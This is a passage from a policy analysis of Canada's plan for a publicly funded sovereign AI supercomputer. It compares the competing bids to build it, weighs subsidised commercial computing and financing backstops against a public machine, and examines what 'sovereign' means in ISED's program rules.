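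### Whether researchers leave for lack of compute

Participants in the 2024 consultation told ISED that Canada was losing skilled people to countries with more research funding and better access to advanced computing. They also said that applicants for AI jobs want to know what equipment they will have. This is plausible, especially for people who train large language models, because their work requires many GPUs.

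But these are the views of employers and researchers who want more compute, and ISED's report has no data on how many people left or why. Participants also mentioned pay, graduate funding and investment capital, which a supercomputer would not provide. ISED also reported that Canada had 3 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2022, the sixth-highest share, and that since 2019 it had published more AI papers per person than any other G7 country. It did so while the Alliance was turning down most requests for GPU time. Canada might have done better with more GPUs, but it kept a strong research community despite the shortage.

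How much a public supercomputer helps keep researchers in Canada probably depends on where they would otherwise go. It could help a Canadian university compete with a foreign one for a new professor. It would do less to keep someone who wants to join a leading AI company, which can offer a much higher salary and many more GPUs. The effect could be tested by comparing departures from research groups that won most of the GPU time they requested with departures from groups that won little.

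### Data that has to stay in Canada

Solomon described the Toronto expansion as "an investment in keeping Canadian data here in Canada". The Digital Research Alliance of Canada also cites data sovereignty in its case for SCIP, along with stronger infrastructure and attracting talent.

The argument for keeping data in Canada is convincing for a minority of users. In ISED's consultation, people who work with health, defence or geospatial data said they had to follow strict rules on where they store it, and some distrusted outside cloud services. But most participants did not consider data location a main concern in getting access to compute. Sensitive projects can also already use public clusters in Canada, so SCIP would give them more capacity and perhaps better security.

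A new machine also would not remove the legal obstacles. Researchers told ISED that institutional, provincial and federal rules on health data often differ. A hospital that is not allowed to share its records with a university today would still need permission after the machine opened. The call is also less strict than Solomon's language suggests. Hemmadi reported that it asks bidders to prioritize keeping data in Canada but does not make this an absolute requirement.

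The data argument has become more important since October 2026, when Canada joined the European Union's supercomputing network. The agreement will give Canadian researchers and companies access to European machines, according to Slashdot's *Canada to Join EU Network of Supercomputers* (2026). That could partly relieve the shortage for open research, but it does not help projects whose data cannot leave Canada.

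### A place to test Canadian technology

New hardware firms often struggle to make their first large sale because customers want to see the product working somewhere else. The operator of a public supercomputer could be the first customer. It could connect a Canadian chip or network device to a small part of the system, let researchers run real jobs on it and publish the results. Participants in the consultation wanted Canadian suppliers included in the compute supply chain, and named photonics (the use of light to carry or process data) and compound semiconductors as Canadian strengths.

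Recent purchases show that Canada is far from building a whole machine with its own technology. Lenovo, a Chinese company, made both Fir and Trillium, with processors and GPUs from the American firms AMD and Nvidia. Most of the $42.5 million for Toronto is also going to Nvidia. Hemmadi reported that SCIP bidders must show they will work with Canadian start-ups and use Canadian hardware, software and services where these are available. Because the requirement to buy Canadian has that limit, it leaves the main GPUs to foreign suppliers, and Canadian firms have a better chance of supplying software, cooling and networking.

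## Who should build and run it

ISED does not appear to have announced a winner by 6 December 2026. In early November ISED still listed the competition as closed, with no recipient. Solomon's compute announcement on 26 November concerned the access fund rather than the competition, as BetaKit reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). Queen's University, one of the applicants, expects results in late 2026.

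Two models for the project are public. The Alliance argued for a single national machine, run by an independent public organisation. Queen's, in Kingston, Ontario, and Simon Fraser University (SFU), in Burnaby, British Columbia, proposed two machines that they would run themselves, with the telecommunications company Bell Canada as their main industry partner.

### One machine under a national organisation

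The Digital Research Alliance of Canada already has a federal mandate to plan, fund and coordinate computing for researchers. The Alliance responded to ISED's February 2025 invitation for statements of interest with its *Statement on the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*, which asked public and private organisations to help it develop a national proposal. The Alliance ran an open call for input from 11 March to 23 April and sent ISED its own statement of interest in May.

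The call for input drew 125 offers to partner, some with cash or equipment and others with land or expertise, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Infrastructure Program SOI Post-Submission Town Hall* (2025). In the same slides, the Alliance recommended that Canada make a single consolidated investment and that a national public entity manage both the hardware and the services around it. It named two non-profits, NCI in Australia and CSC in Finland, and the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as possible models.

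The Alliance thought the $705 million then on offer was too little. It drew up three budgets, with $505 million, $555 million or $605 million for building and running the machine and the rest for services. The April 2026 call offered about $890 million for the Build Layer alone, $285 million more than the largest of those amounts.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada next looked for a site, and set out its requirements in *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Infrastructure* (2025). Offers were due by 15 August 2025. A university or government could sell its property or lease it for 99 years, but a private owner had to sell. The Alliance preferred an existing building that the owner would refit. It planned to draw up a shortlist, commission an outside technical review, check zoning, permits and power, and invite the best candidates into its proposal in September or October.

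It sorted partners into four tiers, apparently by role: real estate owners, technical support providers, organisations already involved in research computing, and companies. It also planned consultations in six cities from Halifax to Vancouver, including Kingston, where a rival proposal was taking shape.

In November 2025 the Alliance's chief executive, George Ross, and its board chair, Feridun Hamdullahpur, made the argument in The Hill Times, an Ottawa political newspaper. In *AI sovereignty depends on scale and consistency*, they argued that the old practice of dividing money among many sites had left Canada with no machine large enough for the most demanding AI work. They said hardware also differed between sites, so researchers had to learn each system separately and could not easily move their work, and some might turn to foreign clouds. They proposed one large supercomputer at one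 site, under an organisation free from "institutional or regional demands".

The problems of scale and consistency are good reasons to build one large machine, but not to have an independent operator, since a university could run it too. The case for an independent operator depends on whether a university would run the machine fairly for everyone else. Ross and Hamdullahpur did not nominate the Alliance for the job, though their description of the ideal operator fits it closely.

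### Two machines under universities

Queen's also submitted a statement of interest in 2025, according to the student newspaper, The Queen's Journal (*Queen's, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system*). It then formed its partnerships through a series of memorandums of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions and leave binding terms for later.

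The first, with Bell, dates from 15 December 2025. According to Queen's University's *Laying the groundwork for Canada's AI and data sovereignty* (2025), Queen's would buy the chips and design, build and operate the supercomputer. Bell would design, finance, construct and maintain the building in Kingston, which would have a system to recapture waste heat.

Queen's and SFU signed their memorandum of understanding on 26 March 2026, three weeks before the call opened. They want the Kingston machine to rank in the world's top 10 and the British Columbia machine in the top 25, according to *Queen's and Simon Fraser University partner to strengthen Canada's supercomputing capabilities* (Rideout, 2026). Users could start with smaller jobs at SFU and move to Kingston when they needed more processors. Academica's higher-education news item *Queen's, SFU sign MOU focused on creation of supercomputing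 system* cites a report that the universities would seek $900 million, slightly more than the call later offered.

Université de Sherbrooke, in Quebec, joined on 22 June. It would contribute research on quantum algorithms, secure communications, energy management and heat recovery, according to *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke* (Queen's University, 2026). The agreement came three weeks after applications closed, so it may not be part of the bid ISED is assessing.

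Sherbrooke has a separate agreement with Bell. Academica's *USherbrooke, Bell sign MOU to collaborate on computing technologies* lists its four areas as post-quantum cybersecurity, hybrid computing, distributed data centres and talent development. The Queen's Journal's *Queen's signs MOU with Université de Sherbrooke to advance national supercomputing system* attributes the same four areas to the agreement between the universities, probably by mistake.

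| | The Alliance's model | The Queen's–SFU proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One machine at one site | One machine in Kingston, one in British Columbia |
| Operator | An independent national public organisation | Queen's in Kingston, SFU in British Columbia |
| Building | Preferably an existing one, refitted | Bell would construct the Kingston facility and help add capacity in British Columbia |
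| Who would own the building | The operator, unless it leased from a public body for 99 years | Not stated in the announcements |
| Companies' role | Suppliers and consortium members | Bell as financier, builder and maintainer, plus other suppliers |

In their March and June announcements, the universities did not identify the lead applicant or say who would own the Kingston building. Lowey (2026), in *Canada ready to build its own world-class supercomputer*, described the building as "turn-key", meaning that Bell would hand it over ready for use, but Bell could either sell or lease it.

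### Confirmed and possible bids

ISED does not publish the names of applicants. Queen's and SFU appear to be the only organisations that have publicly confirmed an application.

| Organisation | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's and SFU | Queen's announced on 22 June 2026 that they had "jointly applied" | Confirmed application |
| The Alliance | Statement of interest in May 2025, site search and Hill Times article | Stated interest |
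| Université Laval | A competitor at Queen's expected it to bid | Speculation |
| Other universities | The Alliance counted at least five major university efforts in the 2025 round, without naming them | Unknown |

The Alliance had still only "publicly expressed interest" when Hemmadi listed the likely bidders in April 2026. An application is likely given the work it had already done, but the Alliance does not appear to have announced one.

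The evidence for a Quebec bid is weaker. Ryan Grant, the technical lead of the Queen's proposal, told Lowey in January 2026 that he expected one, "probably" from Laval. He also expected a proposal from SFU, but two months later SFU was his partner. Laval has relevant experience, as it hosts the AI cluster TamIA in a former particle accelerator on its campus. However, it launched TamIA with Mila, the Alliance and the regional computing organisation Calcul Québec (Université Laval, 2025), so it could just as well have joined an Alliance bid as led its own.

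No Prairie university appears to have announced a bid, and it is unclear whether the University of Toronto led or joined one. Bidders may have had good reason to keep quiet, since a consortium negotiating for land, power and chips gains little by revealing its plans to competitors.

### Independence and accountability

Ross and Hamdullahpur's argument for an independent operator became somewhat weaker when the April 2026 call left the allocation of computing time to the National Service Layer, even on a machine at Queen's. The builder will still choose the hardware, control the scheduling software and run the testbed for Canadian technology, and it may sell access to companies. A university could favour its own interests in any of these roles, but it would have much less power than if it also chose the projects.

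The Alliance has competing interests of its own. Its members include more than 100 universities, colleges, research hospitals and institutes, so it is independent of any one of them but not of the sector. It also distributes federal money to organisations that may bid against it. Lowey reported that SFU's Fir received more than $40 million in federal funding, in a round of upgrades paid for mainly through the Alliance. In 2025 the Alliance proposed that ISED use a framework the Alliance had developed to assess the statements of interest, including the Alliance's own.

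Queen's and SFU have promised access for users across Canada, but their announcements contain no details of a joint board or of how they would settle disagreements. ISED requires one lead applicant to sign the contribution agreement, which helps because it makes a single institution answerable for both machines. That institution would still have to enforce the terms on a partner more than 3,000 kilometres away.

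ISED could also choose the universities to build the system and the Alliance to serve its users. The Alliance describes itself as the only national provider of identity management, data cybersecurity and training for research users, which makes it a strong candidate for the National Service Layer. If the Alliance won both parts, the two layers would be easier to coordinate, but one organisation would both build the machine and decide who used it.

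### Experience and speed

The Queen's–SFU team has the stronger technical record on paper. Grant's laboratory writes software for some of the world's largest computers. His colleague Ian Karlin came from Nvidia and was technical lead for two forthcoming American supercomputers. Before that, he led performance evaluation for El Capitan, which topped the world ranking when Queen's hired him. SFU has the operating experience. Simon Fraser University's *SFU joins forces with Queen's University to build secure, made-in-Canada supercomputing capability* (2026) reports that the university's system supports more than 24,000 researchers and industry partners, and that its data centre has a power usage effectiveness of 1.07, against an industry average of about 1.56.

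But no Canadian institution has run a machine of the size they propose. In January 2026, Lowey said a typical top 10 system scored 250 to 300 petaflops, 11 to 13 times the score of Canada's fastest system at the time. Grant told him that building on that scale is "very, very different" from building a 20-petaflop system, and argued for using people who have done it before. That is a good argument, but it also means the bid relies on a few specialists whom other laboratories and companies would like to hire.

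The Alliance can point to its experience managing national programs and large sums of public money. Hemmadi reported that ISED awarded the Alliance $341 million in April 2025 under a different program for research infrastructure. It can also draw on a workforce of more than 200 people across the country. But much of the hands-on experience with the machines is at the universities that host them, and the university that hosts the most powerful one is part of a rival bid.

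The universities also seem to be ahead on the site. Queen's was already planning for Kingston in August 2025, while the Alliance was still collecting offers. In January, Grant called the Queen's proposal "very shovel-ready" and hoped to finish the architectural drawings before the call opened. The facility would still have to be built, however, and new construction could miss the 18-month target. The Alliance could make up the lost time if it found a suitable building to refit. It had many sites to choose from, though it had noticed that some in the 2025 statements of interest lacked the necessary power, zoning or ownership.

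The partners could reduce the risk for SFU's side by opening the machine in British Columbia first, meeting the target there and adding Kingston later. SFU says it has "deployment-ready sites", which would suit such a plan, but the announcements contain no schedule. Bell's role in adding capacity in the province suggests that SFU's present data centre may be too small for a top-25 machine.

### One site or two

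Grant agrees with the Alliance about scale. He told Lowey that splitting the federal money among three machines, each a third of the size, would be a mistake because none would be globally competitive. His own bid now has two machines. That is consistent with his argument if the second is much smaller than the first, but spending in British Columbia still leaves the partners less for Kingston.

The benefits depend on the design. Grant recommends "readiness systems", smaller copies of a main machine on separate power grids. Researchers would test their programs on a copy and move them to the main machine once they work. Staff in another region would learn the system, and some computing could continue if the main site lost power.

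An exact copy would also meet the Alliance's objection to multiple systems, since users would only have to learn one kind of machine and could move their work without rewriting it. If Queen's and SFU bought different hardware, they would recreate on a larger scale the problem that Ross and Hamdullahpur described. The universities have called the two machines complementary, which could mean identical or different hardware. ISED should insist that they specify which before it signs, because the value of the second site depends largely on whether the machines match.

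Location matters little to most users because they log in over a network, and Grant said that most do not need physical access. A second site matters more for jobs and training, and for political support, since a national project in one province can look like a regional one. The Queen's–SFU plan would still put hardware in only two provinces. Its Quebec partner, Sherbrooke, would not host a machine, and the announcements name no university in the Prairies or Atlantic Canada. The Alliance would have hardware in one place and rely on fair allocation to serve the rest of the country.

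### Dependence on Bell

The Alliance prefers to own its data centre, but SCIP restricts land and building costs, so the Alliance could have to look for money elsewhere. In Kingston, Bell would provide the financing.

Bell will presumably want that money back through rent, fees or a sale, and the universities have not published the terms. Rent could be a problem because it would compete with other overheads under ISED's limit on operating costs. Grant also wants to recover part of the initial investment from companies that use the machine, and to use the income to keep it up to date. That would help the budget but give the operator a reason to favour paying customers, which is the kind of commercial pressure Ross and Hamdullahpur warned about.

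Bell has commercial interests in AI computing beyond Kingston. It plans a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan, four times the 300 megawatts of AI capacity that Boston Consulting Group counted in all of Canada, as Scott (2026) noted in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. A start-up that needed more computing time than the public machine gave it would be a natural customer for Bell. Buying from Bell could help Canadian firms expand without moving to a foreign cloud, but it would also give Bell an interest in how much work the public machine accepted from companies.

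The division of labour limits Bell's influence. Queen's would keep control of the chips, the architecture and daily operation, so it could replace the hardware without changing landlords. Changing landlords would be much harder, because a supercomputer depends on its building's power and cooling. Queen's could protect itself with a long lease, an option to buy the building and a guarantee that Bell has no say over who gets access. The Alliance would avoid this dependence by owning its building, if it could find the money to buy one.

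## The case for commercial capacity and subsidised access

A company with an AI product needs computing power on a different schedule from a university laboratory. Its needs rise and fall with customer demand, and it can lose a market if it has to wait several months. Supporters of commercial capacity argue that public money helps these companies more when it goes towards building private data centres or paying part of the bill for computing time.

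Many people who make this argument also want the supercomputer. Sean Mullin, a former lead economic adviser to the prime minister, helped design the Compute Strategy, which pays for both. Bell has asked governments to buy computing from Canadian-owned providers and is also a partner in the Queen's–SFU bid. In its "AI for All" strategy, ISED lists both a "world-leading supercomputer" by 2031 and better access for smaller firms as goals.

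The strongest argument for commercial capacity is scale. Torys (2026) put the per-megawatt cost of an AI data centre at about $10 million for the building and more than $30 million for the computing equipment. Bell's planned Saskatchewan buildout, which BetaKit reported at $50 billion, works out to about $42 million per megawatt. At $40 million per megawatt, 500 megawatts would cost $20 billion, more than twenty times what the SCIP call offers. Ottawa is unlikely to spend that much itself, but private investors might if the government took on some of their risk.

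Before the 2025 budget, Simon Ahdoot, chief executive of the Montréal firm Hypertec, argued that the government should underwrite loans to data-centre developers or their customers, making borrowing cheaper, rather than fund data centres directly. "There's a lot of money out there to put into AI," he said (Hemmadi, 2025, *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals*). John Watson, who runs Bell's business division, preferred government purchases and tax incentives for companies that buy Canadian. Both executives' firms would profit from these policies, but the financing problem they describe is real.

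### Why start-ups have trouble buying compute

"Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab told Scott in November 2026. In its June 2026 strategy, the government made the slightly different complaint that small and medium-sized firms have "no affordable domestic option", The Logic reported.

High prices and full data centres call for different remedies. A subsidy lowers the price of computing time for the company that receives it. But if every data centre is full, a subsidy cannot add computing time, and it mostly helps one buyer outbid another until someone builds more capacity.

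There is some evidence that the data centres are full. In a statement published by the Government of Canada (2026), Telus's chief executive, Darren Entwistle, said that demand had "completely sold out" the company's first AI data centre, in Rimouski. He was promoting his company's next projects, but paying customers are better evidence of demand than applicants for a subsidy. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* reports that Solomon has called the access fund "oversubscribed", but that was to be expected because the fund was offering to pay at least half the bill.

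### How a data centre gets its financing

New data centres could relieve the shortage, but young Canadian companies are poorly placed to get them built. The difficulty arises in stages:

1. A developer finds a site with enough power and estimates the cost of the building and chips, which can run to billions of dollars.
2. It looks for lenders, because few developers can pay that much themselves.
3. The lenders want to know who will pay for the computing time. They cannot rely on selling the chips if the project fails, because newer models quickly reduce their value. They therefore want customers to commit to large purchases before construction begins.
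4. The lenders check whether those customers will still be able to pay in several years. A five-year contract is poor security if the customer has enough cash for only eighteen months.
5. The developer signs up the largest and safest customers it can find, and these are often foreign technology companies.

Long contracts matter more for GPUs than for ordinary cloud computing. A speaker on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, explained that a conventional cloud company can rent out cheap, standard hardware by the hour and earn margins of 50 per cent or more, partly by selling additional services. GPUs cost much more and their buyers are very sensitive to price, so a seller without contracts could easily lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

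Mullin told Scott that smaller firms face a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem". They need compute to build a business, but they need an established business before a developer will reserve compute for them. Strong demand makes this worse, because developers can choose their customers and have little reason to take a chance on a start-up.

### Offtake agreements and backstops

A government can make a weak group of customers acceptable to a lender in two main ways. It can sign an offtake agreement, promising to buy a set amount of computing time, or it can provide a backstop, promising to cover some or all of the shortfall if other customers fail to pay.

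A hypothetical developer borrows $300 million for a data centre and owes the lender $80 million a year for five years. Running costs, including power and staff, are $20 million a year, so the centre needs $100 million a year. A group of start-ups agrees to buy all its computing time for $120 million a year, which is enough if they all pay. In a bad year, some of them fail and the others pay only $60 million. After running costs, that leaves $40 million for the lender, half of what it is owed.

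| Invented example, $ million a year | No federal support | Offtake agreement for two-thirds of the capacity | Backstop of up to $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups pay in a good year | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Start-ups pay in a bad year | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Government pays in a good year | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Government pays in a bad year | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Available to the lender in a bad year (80 owed) | 40 | 80 | 80 |
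| Computing time the government receives | None | Two-thirds | None, unless the contract says otherwise |

Both the offtake agreement and the backstop protect the lender completely in a bad year. The offtake agreement costs the government $400 million over five years whatever happens, but the government gets computing time that it can use or resell. If the chance of a bad year is 30 per cent, the backstop is expected to cost $12 million a year (0.3 × $40 million), or $60 million over the five years. This lower expected cost makes backstops appealing to a government with little money to spend.

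But the expected cost can be misleading, because start-ups in the same industry tend to fail together. This makes five bad years in a row much more likely than if each year were independent, and five bad years would bring the cost of the backstop to $200 million. A government that had backed twenty such centres might have to pay for all of them at once, probably during a slump in AI investment when its revenues were also falling.

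Solomon raised this risk in November 2025, saying developers had made "lots of requests for the government to backstop" their projects. He added that demand for AI computing might not rise smoothly, so the government had to be as cautious as any private investor, Hemmadi reported.

### From the 2024 financing plan to the 500-megawatt pledge

Ottawa had been considering ways to finance data centres for two years before Budget 2026. In December 2024 Trudeau's government committed $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, and hoped this would lead to $45 billion in projects. Hemmadi reported that the program never launched.

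Carney's first budget did not revive it. The budget gave Solomon the power to negotiate with developers and allowed the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a $45 billion federal lender, to back data centres, but it included no new capital for his deals. A senior official told Hemmadi that an agreement might include a revenue guarantee or a government promise to buy computing time. In January 2026, ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals for data centres of more than 100 megawatts. The government offered memorandums of understanding to the developers it selected but did not indicate whether it would provide funding, according to BetaKit's *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada*.

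Budget 2026 went further, promising to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute through "new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements". The government has used similar tools for mining and carbon-capture projects. Scott reported that the details were still being worked out, but that the government appeared ready to pool demand from many smaller companies and guarantee their committed purchases. In the invented example, a promise to buy any computing time the start-ups did not buy would cost the government $60 million in the bad year, and it would receive half the centre's computing time.

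Someone would then have to use that time. Solomon has spoken of the government "becoming our own best customer", according to BetaKit's *Minister Solomon*. Federal departments need computing for sensitive data, but they could not move quickly. ISED estimated that moving its own computing off Amazon's cloud would take up to three years, and thought other very large cloud companies were the only likely alternative. If the government bought time it was not ready to use, the offtake agreement would in practice be an expensive backstop.

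Mullin considers 500 megawatts a reasonable target. He told Scott it would be "quite a lot right now" but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The consultancy BCG counted 300 megawatts of AI capacity in Canada and estimates that the country will need about 1,300 by 2030 to serve its own workloads. The pledge would fill half of that 1,000-megawatt gap if all 500 megawatts were additional.

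They may not be. BCG also counts 3,500 to 4,000 megawatts of planned capacity, around three times its estimate of domestic need.

| Developer | Plans in Canada |
|---|---|
| Bell | 1.2 gigawatts in Saskatchewan, and six data centres in British Columbia at about $300 million over three years |
| Telus | Three large AI data-centre projects in Vancouver and Kamloops, in partnership with the federal government |
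| Microsoft (US) | A $7.5 billion expansion of its AI data centres |
| Hypertec | A $250 million testbed, plus projects worth billions through its subsidiary 5C Group |

Bell and Cohere, a Toronto developer of AI models, also agreed with two other Canadian companies in June 2026 to build sovereign AI infrastructure, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026). Lockwood notes that Hypertec has offered to reserve up to 50,000 GPUs for Canadian use.

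Not all of these projects will be built. British Columbia and Quebec ration power to data centres, developers in Alberta have complained about how the regulator allocates it, and a federal guarantee does not provide a grid connection. If developers build even half of what BCG counts, Canada will have more than enough AI capacity for its own needs, and the important question will be who gets to use it. The best use of a guarantee would then be to reserve part of a new data centre for Canadian start-ups that would otherwise lose out to larger foreign customers. The government should write that reservation into the contract, because a guarantee without one might only make a profitable project cheaper to finance.

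### The support for Cohere

Cohere's agreement with the government is an early test of this approach. In December 2024 the government awarded the company up to $240 million to help pay for computing at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, built by the American cloud company CoreWeave. Cohere is the anchor tenant, the main customer whose commitment makes the project possible, according to Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*. The federal money therefore helped a young company become the kind of customer a developer wants.

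Lockwood infers that the $240 million came from the AI Compute Challenge, the part of the Compute Strategy meant to attract private investment. If so, one company received up to 34 per cent of the Challenge's $700 million. The $240 million is also about twice what the access fund has awarded to 89 companies. ISED's *AI Compute Challenge* still invites applications, with priority for projects that can add capacity soon.

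The project moved quickly. Hemmadi reported in November 2025 that CoreWeave had built the data centre and that other Canadian AI companies would also use it. The call for applications to build the public supercomputer opened five months later. The comparison favours commercial capacity, although CoreWeave may have been planning to build in Canada anyway.

### How the access fund works

The AI Compute Access Fund helps companies that are too small to support a data centre on their own. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 500 employees and either earn revenue or have raised a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large venture capital investment. It must also be developing an AI product or service and have a plan to sell it. The fund considers between $100,000 and $5 million of computing costs per project.

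| | First call (closed July 2025) | New call (opened November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's share, Canadian provider | Two-thirds | Up to 80%, if the provider is Canadian-owned |
| Fund's share, other providers | Half | Up to 50% |
| Company's share of a $1 million bill | $333,000 or $500,000 | $200,000 or $500,000 |
| Sectors | AI products in any field | Health and life sciences |
| Result | $118 million for 89 companies | Applications due 4 January 2027 |

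The deadline comes from Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Sources differ on what the lower rate covers. BetaKit says it covers cloud AI services in general, while Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, limits it to other providers based in Canada. If Faisal is right, companies can no longer get help paying for computing they buy abroad.

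The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 awards on 12 May, worth $66 million. Recipients include SenseNet, which uses AI to detect wildfires, and Spare, which uses it to plan public transit routes. Another 45 companies received $52 million in November. The average award across both groups is about $1.3 million.

On the same day in November, Solomon opened the next phase with the $700 million first promised in the government's June strategy. This money is separate from the $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge. He said that encouraging companies to use Canadian providers would "create the demand that supports investment" in Canadian-owned infrastructure. The higher rate is therefore meant to help finance new data centres as well as lower companies' bills. It helps with financing much less than an offtake agreement would, because a project lasts at most three years and each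 company chooses its own supplier.

The fund has also been slow. Companies that applied by July 2025 waited more than nine months for the first awards, and the second group waited almost sixteen. That is a long time for a start-up with limited cash, and it weakens the claim that subsidies deliver compute quickly. About $882 million of the $1 billion remains, nearly as much as the SCIP call offers. Faisal reported that the program runs until 31 March 2030. To commit the rest by then, ISED would have to award money almost four times as fast as it has since the fund was introduced in March 2025.

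### Would companies have bought the compute anyway?

Some of the money probably pays for computing that companies would have bought anyway. According to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*, companies can apply without a contract for computing services, but they need one before they can sign a funding agreement. This requirement protects the government from paying for projects that never start, but it also favours companies that have already decided to buy.

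Suppose a company planned to spend $900,000 on computing but, with a two-thirds subsidy, buys $1.5 million worth. The government pays $1 million, but the company buys only $600,000 more computing than it had planned. The other $400,000 reduces the company's own spending from $900,000 to $500,000. The company may use the savings to hire engineers or stay in business longer, which are real benefits but do not increase the amount of computing it buys.

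ISED can limit this by making its contribution repayable when a proposal is strong but has little public benefit, and it can waive repayment if the company reaches agreed milestones. Because the fund is oversubscribed, ISED could also measure the effect directly by comparing how much computing companies bought in the two years after they narrowly won or narrowly missed support.

The same doubt applies to Cohere, at a larger scale. Stan reported that Cohere raised $7 billion in October 2026, in a round the federal government also backed. A company that can raise that much can pay for its own computing. But Cohere had less access to capital in 2024, and the early support may have helped it grow.

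### How much of the money leaves Canada

Subsidies can also end up with foreign suppliers, as happened when Cohere bought computing from CoreWeave. The risk arises because most AI computing power is outside Canada. The United States has nearly 75 per cent of the world's total, according to Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine. ISED itself describes Canada's sovereign capacity as "nascent", particularly in cloud services.

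The 80 per cent rate is the government's answer, but it gives Canadian-owned providers room to raise prices. A company pays 20 cents of each dollar it spends with a Canadian-owned provider and 50 cents elsewhere, so the Canadian provider could charge up to two and a half times as much before its customer would save money by switching. Under the first call's rates, it could charge only one and a half times as much. Competition between Canadian providers should keep prices below that limit, but it will have little effect while their data centres are full. Some of the extra subsidy may therefore become profit for cloud companies. The higher rate also attracts less private money, since companies contribute 25 cents for each federal dollar, compared with 50 cents before.

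Much of the money spent on a data centre goes abroad for chips, whoever owns it. According to Torys, computing equipment accounts for about three-quarters of the cost. In BetaKit's *What is the economic promise of a Canadian sovereign cloud?*, an interviewee conceded that Canada may have to buy American hardware such as Nvidia's in the short term, but argued that government contracts could later give Canadian chip designers a market. SCIP also depends on foreign chips, so the money going abroad is a poor reason to prefer a public machine. The legal reasons for preferring Canadian owners are separate.

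### Ownership and ageing hardware

The access fund pays for computing time, so it leaves the public with no asset once companies have used that time. A guaranteed private data centre still belongs to its developer. The $890 million for SCIP would instead pay for a machine that public institutions control and can share among many users for several years.

Supporters of commercial capacity can reply that a publicly funded supercomputer loses value quickly. The public clusters that Canada opened in 2025 use H100s, which newer chips already outperform, so a supercomputer that opens in 2028 could be outdated well before its federal funding ends in 2033. A company with a subsidy can move to newer chips when its contract ends. It also avoids applying for time on a system designed mainly for research, which may be poorly suited to a product with daily customers.

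This reply works better for the access fund than for guarantees. Chips in private data centres also lose value as they age, and the owners include that loss in the price of computing time. On a short contract, the owner bears the risk that prices will fall faster than expected. A ten-year offtake agreement at a fixed price would shift that risk to the government, which could end up paying 2027 prices to use old chips it doesn't own. To avoid this, the government could sign shorter agreements or require the developer to replace the hardware partway through. Lenders would be less willing to accept either term, because they rely on the certainty of a long, fixed contract.

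Commercial subsidies also leave out many of the people SCIP is meant to serve. University laboratories cannot apply to the access fund, nor can start-ups that have neither revenue nor Series A investment. A company that wants to train a large model would soon reach the $5 million limit. Moving SCIP's money into the fund would help more companies sell AI products but do almost nothing for researchers waiting to run ocean and star simulations on Trillium.

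## How much control Canada would have over the machine

Canada would probably have much more control over how the machine is run than over its main chips and the code that controls them. The winner of the SCIP competition would choose the equipment, run the machine in Canada and answer to ISED for both. But American companies would probably still design the chips and write much of the code, and US export law would still apply to the chips in Canada.

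### How ISED defines "sovereign"

In the program guide, ISED defines sovereign AI compute infrastructure as a system in Canada, under Canadian governance, that keeps data, operational control and decision-making in the country. The definition has four parts:

- **Data.** Canadian data has appropriate protection, and the people who manage it give priority to keeping it in Canada.
- **Infrastructure control.** Canadian entities own the core computing and storage equipment or control it by contract, with safeguards against foreign restrictions on its use.
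- **Governance.** Canadian institutions decide what goes into the system, who may use it and for what purpose. They need enough technical expertise, and enough right to audit the technology, to make those decisions themselves.
- **Supply chain.** Parts may be foreign, but contracts should favour Canadian integration and support where possible. They should also limit lock-in, the dependence on one supplier that makes switching expensive.

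ISED's wording is inconsistent on three points that matter a good deal to a bidder.

| Subject | Looser wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Where data stays | "prioritizing data residency in Canada" | The system "ensures data residency" |
| Foreign restrictions | Safeguards that "limit instances" of them | A foreign party "cannot unilaterally restrict use or access" |
| Ownership | "owned or contractually controlled by Canadian entities" | "Canadian ownership and control" |

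The stricter phrase on ownership comes from ISED's FAQ, and the other five from the guide. Torys took the looser wording on data and foreign restrictions as a sign of flexibility, since some uses of the machine are more sensitive than others. Flexibility makes sense for data, because an astronomer may need to share results with colleagues abroad, while a hospital may have to keep its records at home. ISED also asked bidders not to burden ordinary research with security measures meant for sensitive data. The contribution agreement could resolve the inconsistency by listing the kinds of data that must stay in Canada.

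Only the looser wording on foreign restrictions is achievable. In the initial screening, ISED looks for safeguards to prevent "extraterritorial restriction", where one country's law limits what people may do in another. No Canadian contract can stop the US government from changing its export rules. Read literally, the screening test would exclude every bid that uses American GPUs, yet ISED encouraged bidders to install as many advanced GPUs as they could.

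The difference between owning equipment and controlling it by contract would matter most in a crisis. If a foreign company owned the GPUs and its government ordered it to withdraw them, the Canadian operator could sue for breach of contract but might not get them back. Solomon's spokesperson, Peter Wall, told Hemmadi that the infrastructure would be "owned and operated here", which is a firmer promise than the guide contains.

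ISED has since set a stricter test for the access fund. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reported that a cloud provider qualifies for the 80 per cent "sovereign compute" rate only if it is a Canadian corporation with Canadian owners and operators, makes its decisions in Canada, and stores and processes data there. Department spokesperson Leela Polushin said that this definition applies only to the fund but that the principle is the same elsewhere.

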